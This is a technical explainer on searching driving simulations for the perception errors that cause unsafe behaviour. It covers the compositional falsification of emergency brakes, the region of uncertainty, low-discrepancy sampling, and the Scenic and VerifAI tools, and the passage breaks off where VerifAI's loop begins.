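# Searching simulations for the perception errors that cause unsafe behaviour

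## Why look for crashes instead of testing the perception network alone?

Falsification tests a machine by searching for a situation in which it violates a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft and robots, mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Some of this work deals with machines that rely on a perception component, usually a neural network, to turn sensor data into estimates such as "car ahead at 40 m". These networks learn from labelled examples, and they may miss an object, report one that isn't there, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. Each of these errors is called a misdetection. Most misdetections do no harm, and the aim of the search is to find the few that do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built two tools for this purpose, a search toolkit called VerifAI and a language for describing scenes called Scenic.

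### An emergency brake

The standard small example is an automatic emergency brake, used throughout *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). The system has a camera, a neural network that detects obstacles in its images, a controller, and the car itself. The controller brakes based on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle.

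These parts form a closed loop, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. The network's output affects the braking, the braking affects where the car is a moment later, and that position determines the next image. So the consequences of a misdetection depend on when it happens.

In an invented example, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, its camera takes ten images a second, and full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. The car needs 25 m to stop, and it travels another 2 m before braking for every image in which the network misses the vehicle. If the vehicle comes into view at 80 m and the network misses it five times in a row, braking starts at 70 m and the car stops 45 m short. If the vehicle comes into view at 38 m, behind a bend, the same five misses leave a gap of 3 m. The network made the same number and kind of errors in both cases, but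 the car violated the requirement only in the second.

### The specification problem

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do. The specification for the whole braking system fits on one line. For the network alone, the obvious candidate is "detect every car in every image", but this requires a mathematical definition of an image that shows a car. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, each from 0 to 255, and the definition would have to pick out every such list that shows a car. Nobody has such a formula. Cars come in every colour and appear at every angle, half hidden behind lorries, or at night as a pair of lamps. A formula that covered all these cases would itself be a perfect car detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

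Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list the difficulty of formally specifying a learned component among five obstacles to proving that AI-based systems are correct. A verifier checks whether a model of the system, in a model of its environment, satisfies a given property, so it cannot be used if nobody can write that property. They argue that formally specifying the learned component "may be unnecessary", because an engineer can instead specify the behaviour of the entire system. Their example is a minimum distance property, which does not mention any component that uses machine learning. They still want a condition at the network's interface for testing, but it can be approximate and inferred from observed behaviour.

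A later revision of the same paper, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), divides the difficulty into three parts. First, perception tasks are hard to define, as above. Second, machine learning uses labelled data as its specification, which covers only the labelled images, whereas a formal property covers every possible input. Third, formal methods traditionally use properties that are either true or false, while machine learning uses numerical scores and cost functions. The revision also gives a more exact order of work, which is to specify the closed-loop system first and then derive the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs that would guarantee that specification. These constraints need not be human-readable.

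In simulation, a program can check whether a car stays at least 5 m from an obstacle without interpreting any image, because the simulator placed the obstacle and has its position. On a public road there is no such record, and the question of what counts as an obstacle returns. The 5 m threshold is also a choice, and drivers in traffic jams constantly break it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate safety properties, which forbid a bad event, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. A useful car needs both, since a car that never moves could satisfy the 5 m rule. This kind of search concentrates on safety properties because one concrete run is enough to show that a system violates one.

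### What a test-set score leaves out

The usual way to judge a network is to run it on a test set, a collection of labelled images that played no part in training, and count. With $fp$ for the false positives (objects invented), $fn$ for the false negatives (objects missed) and $l$ for the number of examples, the error rate is

$$\text{err} = \frac{fp + fn}{l}.$$

Every error adds the same amount to the error rate, so the rate doesn't show which errors are dangerous. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) find the same fault in the more elaborate scores that detection benchmarks use. For example, missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall (the share of real objects that the network finds) as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

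Kaul and colleagues propose to score a missed object by the hardest braking that avoiding it would have required, and a phantom object by the speed the car would have lost to needless braking. On two large collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for criticality. These percentages depend on those thresholds, so they do not measure the share of errors that are harmless in general. The length of an error can also be a poor guide to its severity. In one case, a detector failed to match a real vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the braking demand peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

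The direction of an error also matters. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, draw two wrong boxes around the same truck. The standard measures of overlap and displacement give both boxes identical values, but one box puts the truck farther away than it is and leaves its near end uncovered, which is the mistake that leads a car to brake late. In an earlier closed-loop study, the group compared detectors' scores with simulated collision rates. Mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, while a score that rewards covering the side of the object nearest the car reached 0.925. The second result calls for some caution because the group designed that score. The ordinary score still carries information about collisions, though it leaves a good deal out. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable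 Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving policies, which plan as well as perceive, and found that scores on recorded data correlated with simulated driving even more weakly than earlier studies had reported.

Several groups are trying to develop better scores for testing the perception network alone. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates "safe" from "unsafe" misdetections by their consequences, and *EPSM* (2025) rates object detection and lane detection together because each affects how safe the other is. These scores improve on counting errors and are easy to compute because they need only recordings. But computing them requires assuming how the car would have responded. A real controller might recover from an error on the next image, or it might make things worse. Kaul and colleagues accept this limit and offer their metrics for screening errors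 before closed-loop validation.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification runs the perception network and the controller together in simulation. Corso and colleagues describe it as a search for a disturbance $\mathbf{x}$ that makes the simulated run $f(\mathbf{x})$ violate the specification. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester may vary. An engineer can replay a run that violates the specification, called a counterexample, to see which image the network got wrong and what the controller did next.

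Formal verification has the opposite aim of proving that no run violates the specification. It requires a mathematical model of the system, must account for every possible behaviour, and scales badly. In 2020, Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions of weights generally too large for it. Falsification can treat the system as a black box because it needs only a simulator that accepts a scene and returns a run. Ordinary testing also needs only a simulator, but it uses a list of cases that someone wrote in advance, whereas falsification generates its own cases and can use earlier runs to choose later ones.

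One counterexample is enough to show that the system can violate its specification, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system never will. More runs without a violation may reasonably raise confidence, but a continuous range of scenes contains infinitely many that nobody simulated. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove correctness for the systems they study. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure would occur on the road. Estimating that is a separate task that requires probabilities for the scenes.

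### Scenes instead of pixels

What should the search vary? Varying the pixels directly is hopeless. Each of the 1.8 million numbers in the image can take 256 values, so the number of possible images is

$$256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3},$$

a figure of more than four million digits. Nearly all of these images are coloured noise that no camera on a road would ever record.

Dreossi and colleagues replace this space with three parameters for a single car on a desert highway: its lateral position, its distance from the camera and the image's brightness. Each runs from 0 to 1, so a scene is a point in a cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close by, in a dark image, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away, in a bright one. A grid with a hundred steps along each edge has a million points, which is a lot to simulate but still manageable. A space of meaningful scene parameters like this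 is called a semantic feature space. A program called a renderer turns each point into the pixels that the network receives.

The space is small, and it yields failures that people can understand. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) reports that its network missed traffic cones because the car behind them was orange, which tells an engineer what to photograph for the next round of training. An engineer couldn't learn this from a failure that consists of altered values in scattered pixels. However, the search can vary only what somebody thought to include. Fog is not one of the three parameters, so searching this cube cannot find a failure in fog.

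### From a formula to a number

The search also needs a rule for judging each run. Temporal logic supplies one. It is a notation for statements about how quantities change over time, and the brake's requirement reads

$$G(\text{dist} > 5),$$

where $G$, for "globally", means that the condition in brackets holds at every moment of the run.

Read as plain logic, the formula is true or false of a run. Temporal logic also has a quantitative reading, which assigns the run a robustness value. For this formula the value is the smallest margin that occurs at any time:

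$$\rho = \min_t \,(\text{dist}(t) - 5).$$

A positive value means that the specification held, a negative one that the run violated it, and the size gives the margin in metres. (The word has nothing to do here with a network's resistance to altered inputs.)

In two short traces of the invented car from above, the stationary vehicle comes into view at 38 m. The network detects it immediately in one trace but misses it for half a second, or five images, in the other.

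| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at once: dist (m) | 38 | 29 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| dist − 5 | 33 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Detected late: dist (m) | 38 | 28 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| dist − 5 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Prompt detection gives a robustness value of 8, and late detection gives −2. With late detection, the car doesn't hit anything, but it violates the specification by two metres, so the search counts it as a failure. A collision, where the distance is zero, would score −5.

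The robustness value $\rho$ gives the search a direction. Suppose a tester darkens the 38 m scene step by step, and the network misses the vehicle in none, one, three and then five of the first images. The verdicts are pass, pass, pass and fail, so the first three do not show that a failure is getting closer. The robustness values are 8, 6, 2 and −2, which do show it. An optimisation algorithm can therefore search for a crash by minimising $\rho$ over the semantic feature space. It simulates a scene, computes $\rho$, chooses the next scene based on the values so far, and stops when a value is negative.

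More complicated requirements work the same way, because each logical operator corresponds to an arithmetic operation. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The value at each instant is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the robustness value of the flight is the smallest of these.

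Such a function can be hard to minimise. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be non-smooth and that quantities with large magnitudes can dominate the others, as horizontal distances in feet may dominate vertical ones here. The function is also flat in places. As long as the network detects the vehicle in the first image, changing the brightness leaves $\rho$ at 8, so the algorithm has no slope to follow.

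Some negative values have nothing to do with perception. If the vehicle comes into view at 28 m, the car stops 3 m away from it even with a perfect network, so the negative value results from the brakes and the speed. For this reason, Dreossi and colleagues search for misdetections only in the "region of uncertainty", the situations that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe when perception is always wrong.

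## How does compositional falsification separate harmful misdetections from harmless ones?

The region of uncertainty is the central idea of compositional falsification, the method that Dreossi and colleagues propose for systems like the emergency brake. "Compositional" means that the method analyses the perception network and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results. The brakes, the controller and the road have only a few inputs, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, but every test of them requires a simulated drive. Testing the network on one image takes a single calculation instead of a drive, though it has vastly more possible inputs.

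### The algorithm

The method needs a simulator of the whole system, a specification $\varphi$ and a set $U$ of inputs. For the brake, an input consists of the car's initial speed, its initial distance from the obstacle and the camera images. One round has six steps.

1. Replace the network with a stand-in that always gives the right answer. The simulator knows where the obstacle is, so this version of the system needs no images. It is the optimistic abstraction, $M^+$.
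2. Simulate $M^+$ for many speeds and distances. Those that satisfy the specification form its safe set, $U^+_\varphi$.
3. Replace the network with a stand-in that always gives the wrong answer. This version is the pessimistic abstraction, $M^-$. Simulate it in the same way to find its safe set, $U^-_\varphi$.
4. Subtract the pessimistic safe set from the optimistic one. The remainder is the region of uncertainty, $U_{rou} = U^+_\varphi \setminus U^-_\varphi$.
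5. Run the real network on images of scenes in that region, and record where it makes mistakes.
6. Put the real network back into the system and simulate the scenes where it made mistakes, looking for counterexamples.

The subtraction sorts the scenes before the network processes any images. If the car is safe even when perception is always wrong, no misdetection should matter, so the subtraction removes the scene. Scenes that fail even with perfect perception, like the earlier one at 28 m, are already excluded from $U^+_\varphi$. In the remaining scenes, the outcome depends on the network.

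The full simulation in step 6 is necessary because the pessimistic stand-in gets every image wrong, while the real network may get only a few wrong, and the car may recover from those. If no run violates the specification, the algorithm updates the region and starts another round, until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The algorithm also returns the scenes that fail under perfect perception, since those reveal a fault in the brakes, the controller or the range of the sensors.

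An engineer can skip the pessimistic abstraction and search all of $U^+_\varphi$. This search finds the same kind of counterexample, but it requires testing the network on more scenes.

### A toy brake with a radar and a camera

In an invented example, a car approaches a stopped car. The radar always detects the stopped car at 30 m. The camera can detect it at 40 m, provided that the network does not miss it. After the first detection the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The specification is only that the cars never touch, a weaker requirement than the 5 m gap used earlier. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car needs a stopping distance of

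$$S(v) = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

With perfect perception the car has 40 m to stop. Setting $S(v) = 40$ gives $v^2 + 6v - 480 = 0$, so the highest safe speed is about 19.1 m/s. If the network always misses the stopped car, only the radar can detect it, which leaves 30 m to stop. Setting $S(v) = 30$ gives a highest safe speed of about 16.2 m/s.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Perception always right | Perception always wrong | In the region of uncertainty? |
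|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | safe | safe | no |
| 15 | 26.3 | safe | safe | no |
| 17 | 32.6 | safe | crash | yes |
| 18 | 36.0 | safe | crash | yes |
| 20 | 43.3 | crash | crash | no |

Below 16.2 m/s the radar is enough, and above 19.1 m/s even a perfect camera detects the car too late. The network's output affects the outcome only between these speeds. If the engineers test speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, they need to examine the network in about a tenth of that range.

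The region also depends on where the run starts. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 35 m away, the upper limit falls to 17.7 m/s. If the car comes into view at 30 m or less, the radar detects it as early as the camera could, and the region is empty.

Even inside the region, many misdetections are harmless. At 18 m/s the car needs 36 m to stop, and the camera can first detect the obstacle from 40 m away, which leaves 4 m to spare. If the camera takes ten images a second, the car travels 1.8 m for each image in which it misses the obstacle. After two misses the car still stops 0.4 m short of the obstacle, but after three it collides. The subtraction narrows the search to scenes where misdetections could matter, but only the full simulation shows whether a particular series of them does.

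### From scenes to images

Step 5 needs images of the scenes in the region. A picture generator produces them from points in the cube described earlier, whose axes are lateral position, distance and brightness.

*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a picture generator works. It places an image of a car on a road background and adjusts properties such as contrast. To make the car look farther away, the generator shrinks it proportionally and moves it towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet.

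The search can test only a limited number of points, and random points tend to form clusters and leave gaps. A measure called discrepancy describes how uneven a set $X$ of $m$ points is. For any box $B$ inside the cube, it compares the share of points that fall in the box with the share of the cube's volume that the box fills, and it takes the largest difference over all boxes:

$$D(X) = \sup_B \left| \frac{\#(X,B)}{m} - \text{vol}(B) \right|.$$

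With 1,000 points, for example, a box that fills 1% of the cube should contain about ten. Dreossi and colleagues use two sequences that keep the discrepancy low.

The Halton sequence generates points by reversing the digits of whole numbers. In base 2, the fifth number comes from writing 5 in binary as 101, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point, which gives 0.101, or 0.625 in decimal. Using a different prime base for each axis gives points in two or more dimensions.

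| Sample | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.750 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.125 | 11 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.625 | 12 | 0.778 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.375 | 20 | 0.222 |

The first coordinate lands in the middle of the interval, then in the middle of each half, then in the middle of each quarter. The tester can stop at any time and still have fairly even coverage.

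A lattice sequence uses irrational numbers instead. In three dimensions its $i$-th point out of $m$ is

$$\left(\frac{i}{m},\ \{i\alpha_1\},\ \{i\alpha_2\}\right),$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are irrational and the curly brackets mean that only the part after the decimal point counts. With $m = 1000$, $\alpha_1 = \sqrt{2}$ and $\alpha_2 = \sqrt{3}$, the first two points are (0.001, 0.414, 0.732) and (0.002, 0.828, 0.464). Because the multiples of an irrational number never repeat after the decimal point, the points do not line up in rows as they would on an ordinary grid.

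*Paracosm* (2019), which presents another tool for testing driving systems in simulation, compares Halton with random sampling in an experiment where a pedestrian crosses the road. Halton sampling spread the tests more evenly and revealed more failures, especially when the number of tests was small. Unlike the active samplers that later tools added, neither method uses earlier results to choose new tests, so both cover the safe parts of the cube as thoroughly as the dangerous ones.

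### An approximate map of the network's mistakes

After sampling, Dreossi and colleagues build a simple approximation of the network. They label each sampled point according to whether the network detected the car, and interpolate between the points to predict the network's output everywhere else in the cube. They then compare these predictions with the network's actual outputs at new points. If the two differ too often, they add more samples and interpolate again. This loop is not guaranteed to end, although the group reports that in practice it always did.

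AlexNet and Inception-v3, the two networks tested, are image classifiers now mainly of historical interest. With 1,000 lattice points and linear interpolation, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 26 of 300 random test points (8.67%) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (17.33%). These figures measure how well the approximation predicts each network's output, not how often the network detects the car. Inception-v3 classified more of the pictures correctly than AlexNet, even though its mistakes were harder to predict.

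The maps showed that AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included too few such pictures. In the related study of picture generation, the group used 1,000 images from a Halton sequence to test two object detectors on a single background with a single car model. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right, while Yolo had one for cars on the far left, and its confidence fell as the car moved away.

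If an approximation predicts a misdetection that does not occur, the engineers waste a simulation, but if it predicts a correct detection where the network actually fails, the scene may never reach the full simulation. The risk of missing a failure this way is greatest when the failure is isolated. Inception-v3 missed a car at one point surrounded by correct detections, and interpolation from the neighbouring points alone would have hidden that failure.

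### The Simulink brake

Dreossi and colleagues tested the complete method on a model of a semi-autonomous car in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle, and the specification forbids a collision. Radars measure distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the brake depends on a camera and an image classifier. When the classifier detects a vehicle, the system enters a warning mode in which the driver should brake, and it brakes by itself if the driver does not.

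The group simulated the model with perfect perception and with perception that was always wrong, and found a region of uncertainty at initial distances above 30 m. They picked candidates from this region, such as an initial speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 m. The distance fixed one coordinate of the picture at 0.2. They chose the other two from the map of AlexNet's mistakes, which showed that the network tended to miss a car near the middle of the road in dark pictures. They then ran the full system with the picture at (0.5, 0.2, 0.2).

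| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | safe |

All six candidates came from the region of uncertainty, but only three led to a collision. With the vehicle 45 m away, a misdetection was harmless at 25 mph but led to a crash at 27 mph. Because a misdetection can be harmless, the method does not stop once it has found one.

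The negative robustness values show that a collision occurred, but they are a poor measure of its severity. Since the specification requires only that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero, the robustness value should be the smallest such distance in metres. No real car can be −24.60 m from an obstacle, so the simulated car presumably continues through it after contact. The Simulink car needs far more room to stop than the toy car, which would stop from 25 mph in about 16 m and would not need its camera at all.

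Two further runs are the best evidence that the misdetections caused the crashes. In the run that began at 27 mph and 45 m, the group moved the vehicle in the picture from the middle of the road to the right-hand edge, where they expected AlexNet to recognise it. The robustness value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. In the run that began at 31 mph and 56 m, moving the vehicle to the left-hand edge raised the value from −24.38 to 12.41. Speed, distance and brightness stayed the same. The model represents the obstacle only as a distance straight ahead, so the sideways shift could affect the run only by changing the network's output.

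The isolated failure of Inception-v3 had no such effect. The misclassified picture corresponds to a distance of 4.88 m, where the brake uses the radar instead of the classifier. From that distance, the car crashed at initial speeds of 4 mph or more, as it did with perfect perception.

These experiments show that the method can separate harmful misdetections from harmless ones, but they are small. The group selected candidates partly by looking at a plot, and reported individual cases rather than what share of the misdetections in the region led to a crash. They also did not compare the method with a search that omits the subtraction, so the study does not show how much simulation the subtraction saves.

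### The cow detector

The 2019 journal version added a second emergency braking system, which Dreossi and colleagues built in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car follows a fixed path and brakes when a neural network detects a cow on the road. The group trained this small network on 800 road images and validated it on another 200, where it was right 95% of the time.

They moved the cow up to 4 m to either side and varied its orientation and the amount of red in the image. The network had 95% accuracy, but a short search with either Halton sampling or an ordinary grid revealed a cluster of misdetections, and one of the plots also showed an isolated failure. When they ran the simulator with the misclassified images, the car hit the cow in most cases.

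This study did not use the optimistic and pessimistic abstractions. The group searched the whole cube for misdetections and then tested them in the full system, where most were harmful. The result therefore supports searching a space of meaningful scene parameters but provides no evidence about the subtraction.

Finding the failures was also easier than removing them. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) added misclassified images to the training set of the same kind of cow detector. The retrained networks classified about 92% of the validation images correctly, but the car still hit the obstacle in the difficult configurations. It was moving more slowly when it did, because the network detected the obstacle earlier. A test that recorded only whether the car crashed would not have shown this improvement.

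### Borders that rest on samples and a handmade map

In the toy example, a formula gives the exact borders of the region of uncertainty. A realistic simulator has no such formula, so the tool Breach estimates both safe sets from a finite number of runs. Suppose the toy car had no formula and its engineers simulated only 14, 16, 18 and 20 m/s. With perception always wrong, they would see safe runs at 14 and 16 and crashes at 18 and 20. If they drew the border halfway, at 17 m/s, they would discard every scene between 16.2 and 17 as safe, although the outcome there depends on the network. The cautious choice is to search everything above 16 m/s, the highest speed at which they saw a safe run. Even this search would miss a small unsafe region between two safe samples.

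The link between scenes and pictures is another source of error. In the Simulink study, Dreossi and colleagues note that it "was manually defined by the user". In all the published pairs, the coordinate is the distance divided by 200 m, so 40 m becomes 0.2 and 56 m becomes 0.28. If the car in the picture for 40 m is as small as a real car would look at 50 m, the method will pair the network's mistake with the wrong braking problem. It could then report a crash that would not happen, or discard a mistake that would cause one. Dreossi and colleagues point out that a simulator or image renderer can supply the link directly. This keeps the picture consistent with the scene, though the picture may still differ from what a real camera would record.

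### Is perception that is always wrong the worst case?

The subtraction also assumes that no pattern of errors is worse than constant error, since it discards every scene in which the car is safe when perception is always wrong. More samples and better pictures cannot remove the need for this assumption. In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues say that the remaining region contains all environment behaviours that could lead to a system failure when the network malfunctions. They also write that "it is expected" that the optimistic safe set contains the pessimistic one. Even if it does, a scene could be safe with no errors and safe with constant errors, and still end in a crash if the network is right on some images and wrong on others.

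For a simple brake and a stopped car ahead, the assumption is reasonable. A detection can only make the car brake, and braking earlier can only leave a larger gap. If the network misses the stopped car in every image, the car brakes as late as it can. Research on the timing of misses is consistent with this. In simulated tests of a car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the intervals without a detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of successful detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, after which five more lead to a crash. In both cases the danger comes from an unbroken series of misses, and perception that is always wrong produces the longest such series.

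The argument no longer holds when the car can also steer. Suppose the toy car is travelling at 15 m/s, where it needs 26.3 m to stop, and changes lanes when its camera detects an obstacle at 40 m. Its radar detects only what is straight ahead.

- If perception is always right, the car moves into the empty lane beside it and passes the obstacle.
- If perception is always wrong, the car stays in its lane until the radar detects the obstacle at 30 m, and it stops with 3.7 m to spare.
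- If perception is intermittent, the network detects the obstacle at 40 m and the car starts to swerve, which takes the obstacle out of the radar's view. At 30 m the network loses the obstacle. The controller concludes that the lane is clear and steers back. When the radar can see the obstacle again, it is only 20 m away, and the car hits it at almost 9 m/s.

The scene is in both safe sets, so the subtraction removes it and the search never tests the network on the images that could cause this crash. Choosing better sample points would not help, because both safe sets are correct.

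A system that controls the brakes but not the steering can fail in a similar way when there is traffic behind. If the network reports a nonexistent obstacle in every image, the car never pulls away and may well satisfy a rule against collisions. But if the false report lasts half a second on a motorway, the car may brake hard in front of a lorry.

Changing outputs also occur on real roads. In 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record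 of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. At 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that plan was no longer possible.

The timeline of this crash shows that the features of the swerve example exist in practice: software that stores past detections, a perception output that keeps changing, and a planned manoeuvre that becomes impossible. It does not prove that intermittent detection was worse than none, since a car that never detected her would presumably have hit her too. The NTSB also gave the probable cause as the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports unstable detection in simulation too. In one run, the driving software Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until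 about half a second before hitting them.

"Always wrong" is also ambiguous when a network can make more than one kind of error. The classifiers in the brake studies only detect whether an image contains a car (or a cow), so there is just one wrong answer. Most driving systems also need an object's position and speed. The network could place a car 1 m too far away, 20 m too far away or in the next lane, and the most dangerous of these errors may change from one moment to the next. Designing a pessimistic stand-in requires choosing among these errors, and the choice changes the region of uncertainty.

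One solution is to let the stand-in give any answer at any moment, and to call a scene safe only if no sequence of answers leads to a violation. The region would then include the swerve, but it would also be much larger and harder to compute. At ten images a second, a five-second run has 50 images, and even with only two possible answers per image there are $2^{50}$ sequences, or about a million billion. A falsifier can search these for a harmful sequence, but the subtraction requires proof that a discarded scene has none.

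Later work mostly replaces the two extremes with richer descriptions of perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath describe verification methods that use either worst-case or probabilistic abstractions of the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) still checks the system under perfect perception, then computes the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. This condition can serve as a requirement for the network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the network with a model that gives each possible answer with a probability that depends on the system's state. This model can represent a network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as long as the probabilities are accurate and capture how errors follow one another.

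*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a related idea while the car is driving, testing the planner with hypothetical objects to decide where the detector should look. In simulation, over three runs of each of 155 routes, it led to significantly fewer unnecessary hard-braking episodes than any other perception method in the comparison. It tests individual places in the current scene, so it does not need to assume that perception is right everywhere or wrong everywhere.

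## How do Scenic and VerifAI search a simulator, and what does a search without failures show?

The brake studies described a scene with only three numbers, but a street with a dozen road users needs far more, and most combinations of values make no sense. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that if a tester placed 12 cars on a map uniformly at random, some would face sideways or backwards and others would overlap. Scenic is their programming language for describing only the scenes a tester wants. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behaviour of the cars and pedestrians in them. VerifAI chooses which of these scenes to simulate and scores the results.

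### A short Scenic program

This invented program tests an emergency brake against a car ahead that suddenly stops. It uses the syntax of 2020.

```
# Load roads, cars and common driving behaviours
model scenic.domains.driving.model

# What the car in front does
behavior CruiseThenStop(delay):
    do FollowLaneBehavior() for delay seconds
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

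# The car under test
ego = Car on road

# The car in front: VerifAI chooses the gap and the delay
lead = Car ahead of ego by VerifaiRange(10, 40),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior CruiseThenStop(VerifaiRange(2, 8))

# Discard scenes that break either condition
require lead in road
require (distance from ego to intersection) > 80
```

To run it, a tester would also have to supply a road map and connect the driving software to the car under test.

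**Objects.** Scenic measures everything else from the object named `ego`. The program gives `ego` a random position on a road but no heading, so Scenic uses the default for cars, which is the direction of traffic at that point.

The program places the second car relative to the first instead of giving map coordinates. The gap runs from bumper to bumper, so the position of the car in front depends on its length, which depends on its model. Scenic works out these dependencies, so the tester can change the car's model without recalculating anything.

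In Scenic, `Range(-5, 5)` draws an angle uniformly between −5° and 5°. The phrase `relative to roadDirection` makes Scenic measure that angle from the direction of the road instead of from north.

A Scenic behaviour is a small program that runs during the simulation. At each time step, Scenic sends every agent's chosen actions to the simulator, advances the simulation by one step, and reads back positions and speeds. A behaviour can therefore react to the car under test, for example by waiting until the car comes within 15 m. A tester can also set one behaviour to interrupt another, for example emergency braking to interrupt lane following.

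**External parameters.** `VerifaiRange` sets the limits of a value, and VerifAI chooses a value within them, which it can do using the results of earlier runs. In this program, VerifAI chooses the gap and the delay, while the angle and the place on the map remain random.

Scenic 3, released in 2023, models objects in three dimensions and requires the word `new` before each object, so the line for the car under test would begin `ego = new Car`.

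### What "require" does

Scenic enforces a requirement by rejection. It draws a complete scene, checks every condition, and starts again if one fails. It also has default requirements, such as that objects must not overlap. On a bend, the point 40 m straight ahead may be in a field, and `require lead in road` rejects any scene that places `lead` there.

If $p(x)$ is the probability density that the program gives to a scene $x$ before the checks, and $R$ is the set of scenes that pass them, the distribution after rejection is

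$$p(x \mid R) = \frac{p(x)}{P(R)} \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Scenic needs $1/P(R)$ attempts per scene on average, or 50 if one draw in 50 passes. These attempts take little compute as long as Scenic can check the conditions without running a simulation. Fremont and colleagues also developed methods that remove impossible parts of the space before drawing.

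`require[0.5]` means that a condition must hold with a probability of at least one half. `require always` means that a condition must hold at every moment of a run. Scenic discards the run if the condition fails, so each rejection may waste a simulation. This form is for restricting the environment, not for stating the safety specification. If a tester wrote "the cars never touch" as a `require always` statement, Scenic would discard the counterexamples that the search is meant to find.

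A Scenic program can be as general as "a car on the road" or as specific as one car at given coordinates. Specific programs are useful for debugging. After finding a failure, an engineer can write that scene as a program and use the `mutate` command to add random noise to positions and headings, or vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, to see which feature matters.

In Scenic, the tester still has to write instructions for what each agent does. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language in which the tester states only what should happen. For an overtaking manoeuvre, the tester writes that one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another and ends 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the same lane. The paper's tool then computes a plan that satisfies this description, turns the plan into trajectories, and checks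 the finished simulation against the description. A Scenic user could write a behaviour for overtaking, or use `require eventually` to reject every run without overtaking.

### VerifAI's loop

VerifAI connects the scene description, the simulator and the specification. One iteration goes as follows.

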